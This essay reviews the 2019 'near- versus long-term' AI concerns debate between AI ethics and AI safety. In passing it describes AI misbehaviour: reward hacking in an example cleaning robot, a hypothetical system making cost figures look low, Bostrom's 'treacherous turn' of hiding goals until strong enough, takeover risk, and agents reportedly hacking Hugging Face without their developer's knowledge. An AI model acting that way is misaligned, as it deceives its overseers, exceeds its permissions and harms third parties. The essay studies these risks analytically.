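# Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" (2019) and the divide it addressed

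## What split did Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh see in 2019?

People who study the effects of artificial intelligence on society often divide their concerns into near-term and long-term. Near-term concerns are about problems that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Long-term concerns are about less certain problems that much more capable AI might cause, such as systems that people cannot control. By the late 2010s, each set of concerns had its own researchers and institutes, and some on each side thought the other was working on the wrong problems.

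In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called this divide a mistake. Their article is a comment, or short opinion piece, in the first volume of *Nature Machine Intelligence* (pages 5–6), and they wrote it by invitation, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of that centre, a University of Cambridge institute that studied risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, led another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) noted in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the Leverhulme Centre, where Jess Whittlestone worked, did wide-ranging work on present and future AI, so neither Cave nor Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote from an institute that dealt only with present harms.

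### Two sets of issues and two groups of people

The abstract of *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* gives privacy and algorithmic bias as examples of short-term issues, and the risk of AI "developing broad superhuman capabilities" as a long-term example. Algorithmic bias is the tendency of some automated decisions to treat one group of people worse than another. In wording quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone, the comment itself describes near-term concerns as "immediate or imminent challenges" with "fairly clear players and parameters", and contrasts them with "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain".

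The labels "near-term" and "long-term" separate concerns by certainty about as much as by time. A dispute over biased software in a criminal court has a vendor, a judge, a defendant and an error rate that people can argue about. In 2019 nobody could name the equivalents for a machine that outthinks people at everything. Later critics of the labels noticed this reliance on certainty.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also distinguish the issues from the people who study them. They write of two sets of issues and of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", where "seemingly" suggests that the communities may be less separate than they appear. Someone can think that privacy and superhuman AI are different subjects and still think that the people who study them can learn from each other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh object to the perception that the issues are "entirely disconnected". They think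 the connections give researchers on each side good reason to take the other's work seriously.

Whether the issues connect is a matter for argument, but showing that the communities are separate requires data on who writes with whom, who cites whom and who funds what. None of the thirteen works in the comment's reference list measured this. In 2019 the evidence for a split between the communities consisted of public statements and the impressions of people who knew the field.

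### The quarrel before the comment

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the long-term side back to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, funding and confidence shrank, and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. They also began to avoid grand forecasts, partly to protect their reputations. Deep learning, the method behind most of the AI advances of the 2010s, then produced applications that could do good or harm immediately, and it made the old forecasts seem less far-fetched.

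The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than any other book to revive long-term concerns. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage called it a seminal contribution and noted Bill Gates and Elon Musk's enthusiasm for it. Brundage also complained that people often mischaracterized Bostrom's ideas.

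Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a March 2015 report on Ng from *The Register*, a technology news site. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng answered the warnings of Musk and Stephen Hawking on behalf of "those of us shipping AI technology". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported his most remembered line from a San Francisco conference: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng did not object to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one.

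Ng was still concerned about AI's effects on society. At the same event, he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and suggested a basic income or payments to people who study. His point was about what anyone can usefully work on. Nobody can do anything productive about crowding on Mars because no one has set foot there.

The AI Now report of 2016, another of the comment's references, gave near-term concerns a research programme. It came out of a symposium that July, which Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google co-chaired. According to the AI Now Institute, about a hundred experts spent a day discussing inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. The White House helped to organise the event. The title included "near-term", but the organisers were also looking beyond the present. NYU Law's announcement, *NYU's Information Law Institute and White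 House jointly present symposium*, refers to decisions due in the next five to ten years.

Crawford also sharply criticized the long-term side in a 2016 *New York Times* article, calling the alarm over superintelligent machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" and pointing to discrimination in the software that shapes how institutions classify people. The charge of distraction became the near-term side's usual complaint.

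Other exchanges that year went the same way. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat, citing a survey in which most of them put it more than 25 years away. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that something that far off can still deserve attention now. They were right about the logic, since Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was close and his argument did not depend on it.

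Some people on the long-term side thought the two sides had little to compete over. Viktoriya Krakovna, in a 2018 article for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, saw hardly any trade-off in money or talent. Krakovna reasoned that people who care most about social justice tend to choose algorithmic bias, while people who care most about the distant future tend to choose superintelligence. The press could, in theory, give nearly all its airtime to current concerns. This argument is conciliatory, but it assumes that the two groups are separate, because it depends on them recruiting different people.

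### Work that fitted neither camp

One of the comment's references is hard to place on either side. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of machine learning systems. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, and nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects).
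- It earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It must learn which stray objects to throw away, although people can check its choices only now and then (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

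None of this requires a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, and they preferred problems that researchers could test on the systems of the time. They expected the same problems to matter more as AI grew more capable, and they judged their approach useful for risks "both short- and long-term". Near the end they list related research, including work on privacy and fairness. They also list a "Futurist Community", with Bostrom's book among its works, whose research had not focused much on modern machine learning.

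"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is good evidence that near- and long-term issues could be studied in a single technical programme. It is weaker evidence that the two communities had come together, since its authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley and wrote mainly for other machine learning researchers. Baum does report an interview in which Amodei said that people from both camps had praised the paper.

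### Baum's earlier attempt at peace

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had outlined a truce between the near-term and long-term camps before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) compared a military drone that kills civilians as well as its targets with a future superintelligence that runs a stock portfolio and ends up attacking people. Both machines do harm while pursuing another goal, so research on side effects would help with both. Baum's full paper appeared online in 2017 and in print in November 2018, two months before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment, which lists it as the first reference.

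Baum calls the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists hold that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI", while futurists hold that it should go to "the potential for radically transformative long-term AI". He admits that this is a generalization and that some experts accept both claims. He bases his account of what drives each side on his own reading, observation and conversations, not on a survey.

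In the sketch, Baum describes very different people within each faction, a variety that the comment's abstract leaves out. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence, which they regard as the old dream of their field. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and these may far outnumber present ones. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias in sentencing also leads some futurists to pass over that bias in favour of the far future. Many presentists study current systems because the work is practical and testable, and they leave social consequences to somebody else, while others, including Crawford, care mainly about those consequences.

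Baum therefore proposes a different division, between "intellectualists", who want to develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want to develop it for its effects on society. Crawford and Bostrom, opponents under the old division, would both be societalists. Baum sides with the societalists, arguing that everyone has a duty to help society, and suggests three things they could do together.

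They could change the norms of the field so that AI researchers see social benefit as part of their job. Baum expects such a norm to last, so researchers who care about consequences would already be in place if today's long-term AI becomes near-term. They could also support technical research that applies to any AI system, and Baum gives the work of Amodei and colleagues as an example. Finally, they could press for policy, because work on near-term rules teaches lawyers and officials how AI works, creates government posts for people who understand it, and can leave behind institutions that outlast any particular technology.

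Baum claims that each of these is a gain for both sides, which is plausible for technical research but less so for norms. Baum advises starting with near-term issues because they interest more researchers, and expects some of the newcomers to reflect on ethics and come to care about future generations. This suits futurists, but a presentist might reasonably see it as a plan to use present harms to recruit people to futurist concerns. The new division also leaves open how societalists should split their time and money between Crawford's problems and Bostrom's. Baum leaves that to the ordinary ethical and political debate in which the dispute began.

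### From near and long term to ethics and safety

In their abstract, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh refer to the short term and the longer term, and to "short-termists" and "long-termists". Later writers usually call the two research communities AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI in use, while AI safety focuses on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and controllable.

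In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, distinguishes that field by its focus on existential risk. In Häggström's account, AI ethics deals with the problems of present-day technology, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. Häggström adds that people commonly describe the difference as one between near-term and long-term issues, and cites the 2019 comment as an example.

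The names for the two sides had not settled when the comment appeared, though the translation is convenient. Amodei and colleagues used "AI safety" for the mishaps of ordinary machine learning systems. Krakovna asked in a title about a trade-off between immediate and longer-term "AI safety efforts", using one name for both sides. A year after the comment, Prunkl and Whittlestone called the whole field "AI ethics and society". Even in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that until a few months earlier he had believed the two terms meant more or less the same thing. Häggström reports that Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

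Crawford and Bostrom fit the later names fairly well. Amodei and colleagues work in AI safety, although their examples were near-term. Ng, the comment's example of a sceptic about distant risks, belonged to neither community.

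## Why did they call the separation a mistake, and does the argument hold?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh believed that people on each side had practical reasons to follow the other's work. Most of their argument holds up, but it offers no guidance on how to divide money or time between present harms and distant risks, and much of the later quarrel has been about that division.

Their case to "long-termists" starts from the idea that early choices about a technology limit later ones. "Technology can exhibit strong path dependence", they wrote. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, quotes the sentence containing those words in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). They count research directions, policies and collaborations on present issues among those early choices. If both claims are true, someone who cares only about the distant outcome still has reason to care how people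 handle AI now.

The argument relies on path dependence, but it may not need a strong form of it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets a very high bar. An event counts only if it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and those effects change how good we should expect that future to be. Few rules about credit scoring would meet that bar. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh claim only that present decisions "could significantly affect long-term outcomes", and for that a rule may only need to survive until much more capable systems arrive. Häggström notes that in 2020 people tended to think their arrival was decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. Shorter forecasts make the premise easier to accept, because a law or research method from 2019 has less time to become irrelevant.

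The argument addressed to "short-termists" is less developed. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* says in its abstract that they "could benefit from" the other side's forecasting and contingency work. That claim depends on a further premise, that people who wait for harms to appear will often act too late. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* supplies it. Algorithmic bias and data privacy were widely recognised as serious problems only after publicised failures, such as racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. As AI spreads into more important parts of society, such harms become harder to repair afterwards.

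The same article also gives a reason to doubt the argument. Worries about human-level AI are so abstract that it is hard to know what they imply for decisions today, and the article recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead instead. A privacy researcher can probably learn more from the long-term side's forecasting methods than from its most famous forecasts.

The abstract contains very little advice. Long-termists "should" look to the short term, while short-termists merely "could benefit" from looking to the long term. The line that introduces *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* adds that the connections "deserve more attention". Neither includes a plan to merge the fields, share a budget or rank one problem above another. Baum's earlier proposal for a truce was more specific about what the two sides should do together.

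### Research, policy and collaboration

Researchers develop methods on the systems they have, and later researchers build on those methods. The comment cites Amodei and colleagues, who give the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its own vision to earn its reward. A more ordinary example is a video site that trains its recommendation software to maximise clicks, because clicks are easy to count. The software learns what people click on, which may differ from what they are glad to have watched. A reliable way to detect that difference would help today's viewers, and might also help people check far more powerful systems later. The later benefit is less certain, because nobody can test a method on a system that does not exist yet.

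Laws also create definitions and offices that later lawmakers inherit. The European Union's AI Act, which came after the comment, illustrates this. While the Act was still a draft, Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, pointed out that it tied the gravity of a risk to the area in which a system is deployed. That approach suits software that controls a water supply much better than it suits a general system, which people can put to almost any use. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models before the Act passed in 2024, so early categories can hinder later lawmaking without preventing changes.

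Some policies already serve both sets of concerns without modification. Before the UK's 2023 AI summit, Jess Whittlestone told TIME that "oversight and accountability and more scrutiny of tech companies" were answers to both present and future problems.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a case for collaboration in a different paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), which examined the habit of describing AI development as a race between companies or countries. They warned that both this description and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. The same pressure may lead one firm to rush out an untested medical tool and another to rush out a much more capable system. Trust between rivals takes years to build, so people who want it in a crisis have to start earlier. Of the three routes, collaboration is the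 most plausible in principle and the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a race that cooperation prevented.

### A parole score and a system with hidden goals

Suppose a parole board uses software that rates each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and nobody on the board can inspect the reasons for a score. If the board denies a man parole, his lawyer cannot tell whether the score reflects his record or his postcode, which may be a proxy for his race. Bank customers who are refused loans because of an opaque credit score are in the same position.

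Now suppose a company hands its purchasing and logistics to a much more capable system, which its developers trained to cut costs. Reported costs fall, but nobody can tell whether the system has learned to cut costs or to make the cost figures look low. As in the earlier example, people see only outputs, and a system can produce good outputs for bad reasons. This illustrative comparison shows both how far the link between near- and long-term concerns extends and where it fails.

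| Method or rule | Parole or credit score | Advanced system with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for examining a model's internal workings | Could expose reliance on a stand-in for race | Could expose an unwanted goal, if the tools work on far more complex models |
| Access for outside auditors, and records of training and failures | Useful | Useful, though auditors need different skills |
| Replacing the model with a short, readable scoring rule | Often feasible, since the inputs are few | No known readable substitute has the same abilities |
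| Comparing error rates across many past decisions | Works well | Weak, since past good behaviour may not continue |
| Appeal and compensation | Can help the person harmed | No help after a permanent loss of control |
| Standards of fairness between groups | Central | Do not settle whether people can control the system |

Rules about access and record-keeping carry over best to long-term concerns. Courts and regulators mostly rely on remedies that come after the harm, and these carry over worst.

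The row on error rates reflects a difference in how systems could respond to being audited. A parole score does not change because somebody audits it. Häggström describes what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which a system whose goals conflict with people's could hide the conflict until it was strong enough to prevail. A long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of such a system's goals. An auditor trained only on parole scores would have no reason to look for this problem, and solving it would not settle what makes a parole decision fair.

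Stressing the similarities between near- and long-term concerns can lead people to neglect some of both. If they think of advanced AI as today's bias problem on a larger scale, they may overlook dangers with no present counterpart. They may also start to treat today's bias as practice for a bigger problem and lose interest in the prisoner it harms now.

### Connected problems still compete

Two problems can be closely connected without being equally urgent. A city's flood defences and fire brigade can share radios and a control room, but the city still has to decide how much to spend on each. Prunkl and Whittlestone identify a tension between working on problems that might be extreme and working on problems that people understand well, and sharing methods does not remove it. Differences in values, of the kind Krakovna described, would also remain.

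Sætra and Danaher try to answer the priority question with ordinary risk management. They place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, and ask for effort in proportion to the risk. Runaway AI might rate as low likelihood and very high impact, while discrimination is close to certain but has less impact than extinction. They compare this to a chemicals firm whose executives worry about both spills next month and the survival of the whole business, and plan for both.

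The method usefully makes people state their estimates, but it cannot supply those estimates, which are what the two camps disagree about. Sætra and Danaher call their own placements hypothetical. They also concede that some critics see choosing which risks to put on the grid as a political act and would not fill it in.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By his rough figures, commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. This is a good argument against dismissing the risk but a much weaker guide to spending, because the value of another year's research also depends on whether the research would change anything. Ng's remark about Mars expressed doubt that the research would be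 useful, and the size of the danger does not remove that doubt.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) go further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. They grant that near-term accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but argue that the two perspectives cannot be partners while one side keeps reasoning as it does now. They object to longtermism, an ethical view on which effects on the far future should dominate decisions. The "long-termists" in Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment need not hold this view. If even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically endless line of future generations, no present injustice can outweigh it. They write that on such a view "one framework is designed to override the other".

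They are right about that calculation, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not answer it in their abstract. Someone who reasons this way will value work on parole software only as far as it helps prevent extinction. But people can be concerned about extinction without relying on the calculation. Price counts the eight billion people now alive, who are the people at risk if the dangerous systems are only years away. Loi and colleagues themselves accept that future people matter and say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously.

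### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Later critics have made Crawford's 2016 charge of distraction more detailed. Loi and colleagues argue that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They add that companies have a motive, since funding safety research lets them look responsible while avoiding accountability for harms they already cause. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that focusing on systems that don't exist yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", as quoted in the institute's *OpenAI's chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety*. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher cite among critics of the 2023 open letters on AI risk, stressed that research funding and attention are limited.

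These claims concern several things, including public concern, research money and corporate strategy. The best experimental evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

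Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years (in the second and third studies), and how significant they would be. The existential headlines worked as one would expect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction objection predicts that ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time, and mostly they did not:

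| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

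"Correction" here means adjusting for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since a researcher who runs many tests will find some effects by chance. The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the critics. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one per category. The p-value for impact in that study implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall there is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

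Their summary, that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, is more accurate than their title. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true", but three surveys of this kind can't establish that.

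The experiments tested the effect of five headlines read in one sitting, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, in samples balanced by ideology and gender. Most importantly, participants did not have to choose between the risks they rated. A person can give both bias and extinction a nine, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one cannot spend the same million on the other.

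Being concerned about a risk is also very different from acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. If talk of extinction moves few people to act, it is unlikely to be drawing supporters away from campaigns against present harms. It could still influence the small number of donors and officials who control most of the resources in dispute.

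Häggström describes two possibilities for resources. If the total available for AI's social effects is fixed, any share AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. If alarm about extinction brings new attention to the whole subject, AI ethics may gain more from that attention than it loses to AI safety. Häggström reports that Grunewald (2023) tracked several measures of attention and resources after existential risk made headlines that spring, and that AI ethics appeared to gain substantially over the rest of the year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also new at the time, so the rise may have had little to do with warnings of extinction.

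Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. The sum shows one funder's priorities. To show that this funding displaced work on present harms, they would also need to show that the money would otherwise have gone to that work. A foundation worried about human extinction might just as well have spent it on pandemics.

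The objection is more plausible for lawmakers' time, which is harder to expand than philanthropy. A parliament with room for one AI bill in a session must choose what to address, a choice no survey participant had to make. How much it gives up depends on what goes into the bill. Giving outside auditors a right of access would help with both parole scores and advanced systems, but licensing only the largest training runs would do nothing for the man whose parole score nobody can explain.

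## Is time the right way to describe the disagreement?

Time is part of the disagreement, but a smaller part than "near-term" and "long-term" suggest. In January 2020, a year after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comment, Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the two labels conflate several differences that researchers should state separately. They agreed that researchers had different priorities and that such a broad field needs some subdivisions, but objected that people used these labels inconsistently and gave them too much weight.

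### Four differences under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four dimensions, each a matter of degree. The right-hand column gives wording from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that fits each dimension.

| Dimension | What a researcher chooses between | Wording from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems, or much more advanced ones | "broad superhuman capabilities" |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future | "longer-term concerns and opportunities" |
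| Certainty | Effects that people understand fairly well, or more speculative ones | "fairly clear players and parameters"; "less certain" |
| Extremity | Effects of any size, or mainly the very large ones | None listed |

Prunkl and Whittlestone did most of this sorting themselves, placing the phrase "longer-term concerns and opportunities that are less certain" under both impacts and certainty. The words about superhuman capabilities come from the comment's abstract, which they did not classify. Together, the phrases define near-term concerns by when they arise and how well people understand them, and long-term concerns by when they arise, how uncertain they are and how capable the AI is. A problem can easily meet one of these criteria but not another.

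Other writers mixed their definitions too. In a 2017 career guide, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is "much more advanced than it is today".

When people describe the disagreement in terms of time, they might mean when AI capabilities arrive or when their impacts occur. The dimensions of certainty and extremity do not refer to time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives for choosing a subject. They concede that the dimensions overlap, since very large effects are often speculative.

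They also point out that people in the same camp can have different reasons for being there. One researcher may study today's systems because advanced AI seems too far off to predict, and another because today's problems seem as grave as any that could come later. News that superhuman AI was five years away ought to trouble the first researcher but might not affect the second.

### What Etzioni's survey asked

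Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Etzioni's 2016 argument with Bostrom as a case where the labels did damage. In his survey, Etzioni asked only when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the questionnaire went to 193 fellows of the main American association for AI, and 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni's conclusion that few experts saw a threat depended on treating 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

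But nobody had asked the fellows about a threat, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and still thought the danger was real. They added that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

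In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk now. This reading fits Etzioni's appeal to the foreseeable horizon, which resembles Ng's remark about Mars. If Etzioni had argued directly against working on the risk now, Bostrom's defenders would have had to name research worth doing decades in advance. Instead, they spent much of their reply on whose survey was better.

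The labels were not the only cause of the disagreement. The quarter of fellows who answered "never" disagreed with Bostrom about the technology itself. Clearer vocabulary would also not have stopped Etzioni from quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, for which Etzioni later apologised.

### Four cases on two axes

Plotting capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other makes room for problems that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" leave out. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the AI Now Institute's research in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They place most of their own research in the area for longer-lasting effects of systems that already exist or are fairly close.

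A recent event is harder to place under the 2019 labels. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the hack at the time. The table compares the break-in with three other cases and adds certainty and extremity to the two axes.

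| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased credit model | Current | Immediate | High | Serious for the people refused, limited overall |
| Lasting inequality entrenched by present systems | Current | Far into the future | Low to moderate | Possibly very large |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Current in 2026 | Immediate | High, since it happened | Limited |
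| Loss of control over superhuman AI | Much more advanced | Possibly permanent, starting at a disputed date | Low | Highest |

The credit model and the loss of control over superhuman AI fit the old labels well, but lasting inequality does not, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect it for that reason. The University of Cambridge article on moving beyond the two labels describes how biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies might together entrench discrimination and lock in far more extreme inequality.

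Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which smaller harms that people call ethical or social accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. If that is possible, bias and misinformation can contribute to existential risk, and AI ethics and AI safety overlap in subject matter much more than the labels imply.

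Harms could accumulate in this way, but it is less clear how they would. A bank can replace a credit model, and legislatures have outlawed discriminatory lending before, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the harms would build up faster than people repair them. People also mean different things by "lasting". A civil rights lawyer may think forty years of unequal lending is a very long time, while the impacts covered in Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) include a totalitarian regime that AI helps to survive for an extremely long time.

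The break-in is the strongest counterexample to the 2019 labels. Systems that people cannot control were the standard example of a long-term concern, but this failure of control involved existing systems, had immediate effects, and had certainly occurred. It also had "fairly clear players", a developer and a victim.

A defender of the labels could answer that a long-term problem had arrived, as Baum expected such problems would. That is fair, but then the labels no longer identify a subject. A researcher who had worked on controlling AI since 2015 would have moved from long-term to near-term concerns without changing topic. Brundage's definition has the same problem, because it refers to "today", which keeps changing, and the agents of 2026 were much more advanced than anything available in 2017.

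Baum's later definitions, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts, partly avoid this. They define near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with "at least human-level general intelligence". Because the second definition is based on capability, "long-term AI" could arrive next year, which makes the name odd.

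The break-in also doesn't settle how much present failures reveal about future ones, so two people could accept every fact about it and still disagree about superhuman AI. Stix and Maas (2021) had already listed this question in *Bridging the Gap* as a likely source of division. Some people see failures in current systems as small demonstrations of later problems with control, while others think such extrapolation is unwarranted.

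### Forecasts and values

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that differences in belief, rather than the date of a problem, may separate the camps. People may disagree about how fast AI will progress, how severe particular harms are and whether anyone can influence the outcome. They may also hold different moral beliefs, such as a special duty to people alive today or to the worst off. Prunkl and Whittlestone expect someone who puts the worst off first to choose work on social justice. That is likely but not inevitable, because someone who thought extinction was close could reasonably count its victims among the worst off.

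Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) provide some evidence about which beliefs matter. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast and classified each premise as a fact, forecast, causal belief, definition or value. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82% reached incompatible conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal beliefs.

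Yann LeCun thinks the risk from AI is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. So time does matter in their dispute, because they forecast the pace of progress differently.

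Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists on one podcast, not AI safety with AI ethics. Their method may also understate the role of values. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unspoken, but only about 9% of their factual ones, so the models had to infer many of the values from the rest of the argument.

Häggström would drop the time labels. He wrote in 2024 that calling something "long-term" "invites confusion" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. He prefers to speak of AI ethics and AI safety, which he thinks differ mostly in emphasis and share the aim of making AI turn out well for society. He sees whether existential risk from AI is real as a central question between them.

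He breaks the case for the risk into three claims: people can build machines vastly better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, they can do so in the not-too-distant future, and unless they take great care, such a machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Only the second claim is about time, and someone who rejects either of the others has no reason to worry, however soon forecasters expect such machines.

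Häggström's sympathy with AI safety shows when he explains why many AI ethicists reject the risk. He finds their counterarguments weak and looks for psychological causes, including a habit of opening talks with jokes about *The Terminator*. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay. His explanation also doesn't account for critics such as Loi and colleagues, who can grant that long-term risks matter and still object to how companies use them.

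Häggström's proposal for an alliance has more merit. He regards AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against accelerationists, who want AI companies to develop the technology with few restrictions. But he acknowledges that people have formed other alliances. In a public debate in June 2023, the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, to argue against the claim that AI poses an existential risk.

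The critic Émile Torres groups AI safety with accelerationism instead, because both have roots in movements that hope superintelligence will eventually be built. Häggström rejects this grouping, though he concedes that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction and kept racing to develop AI. Torres objects to building superintelligence at all, so waiting longer or designing it more safely would not settle the dispute.

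The old vocabulary is still in use despite Häggström's advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) sorts risks into current, short-term, mid-term and long-term. Its main complaint, however, is about capability. It argues that debate about artificial general intelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

### Looking 5 to 15 years ahead

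Another response to the divide is to study the period between the near and long term. The University of Cambridge article bases its case for this on the Collingridge dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are plain it is often too late to change them. The article calls the window of 5 to 15 years a "sweet spot", near enough to extrapolate from current research but far enough off that the effects are not yet entrenched.

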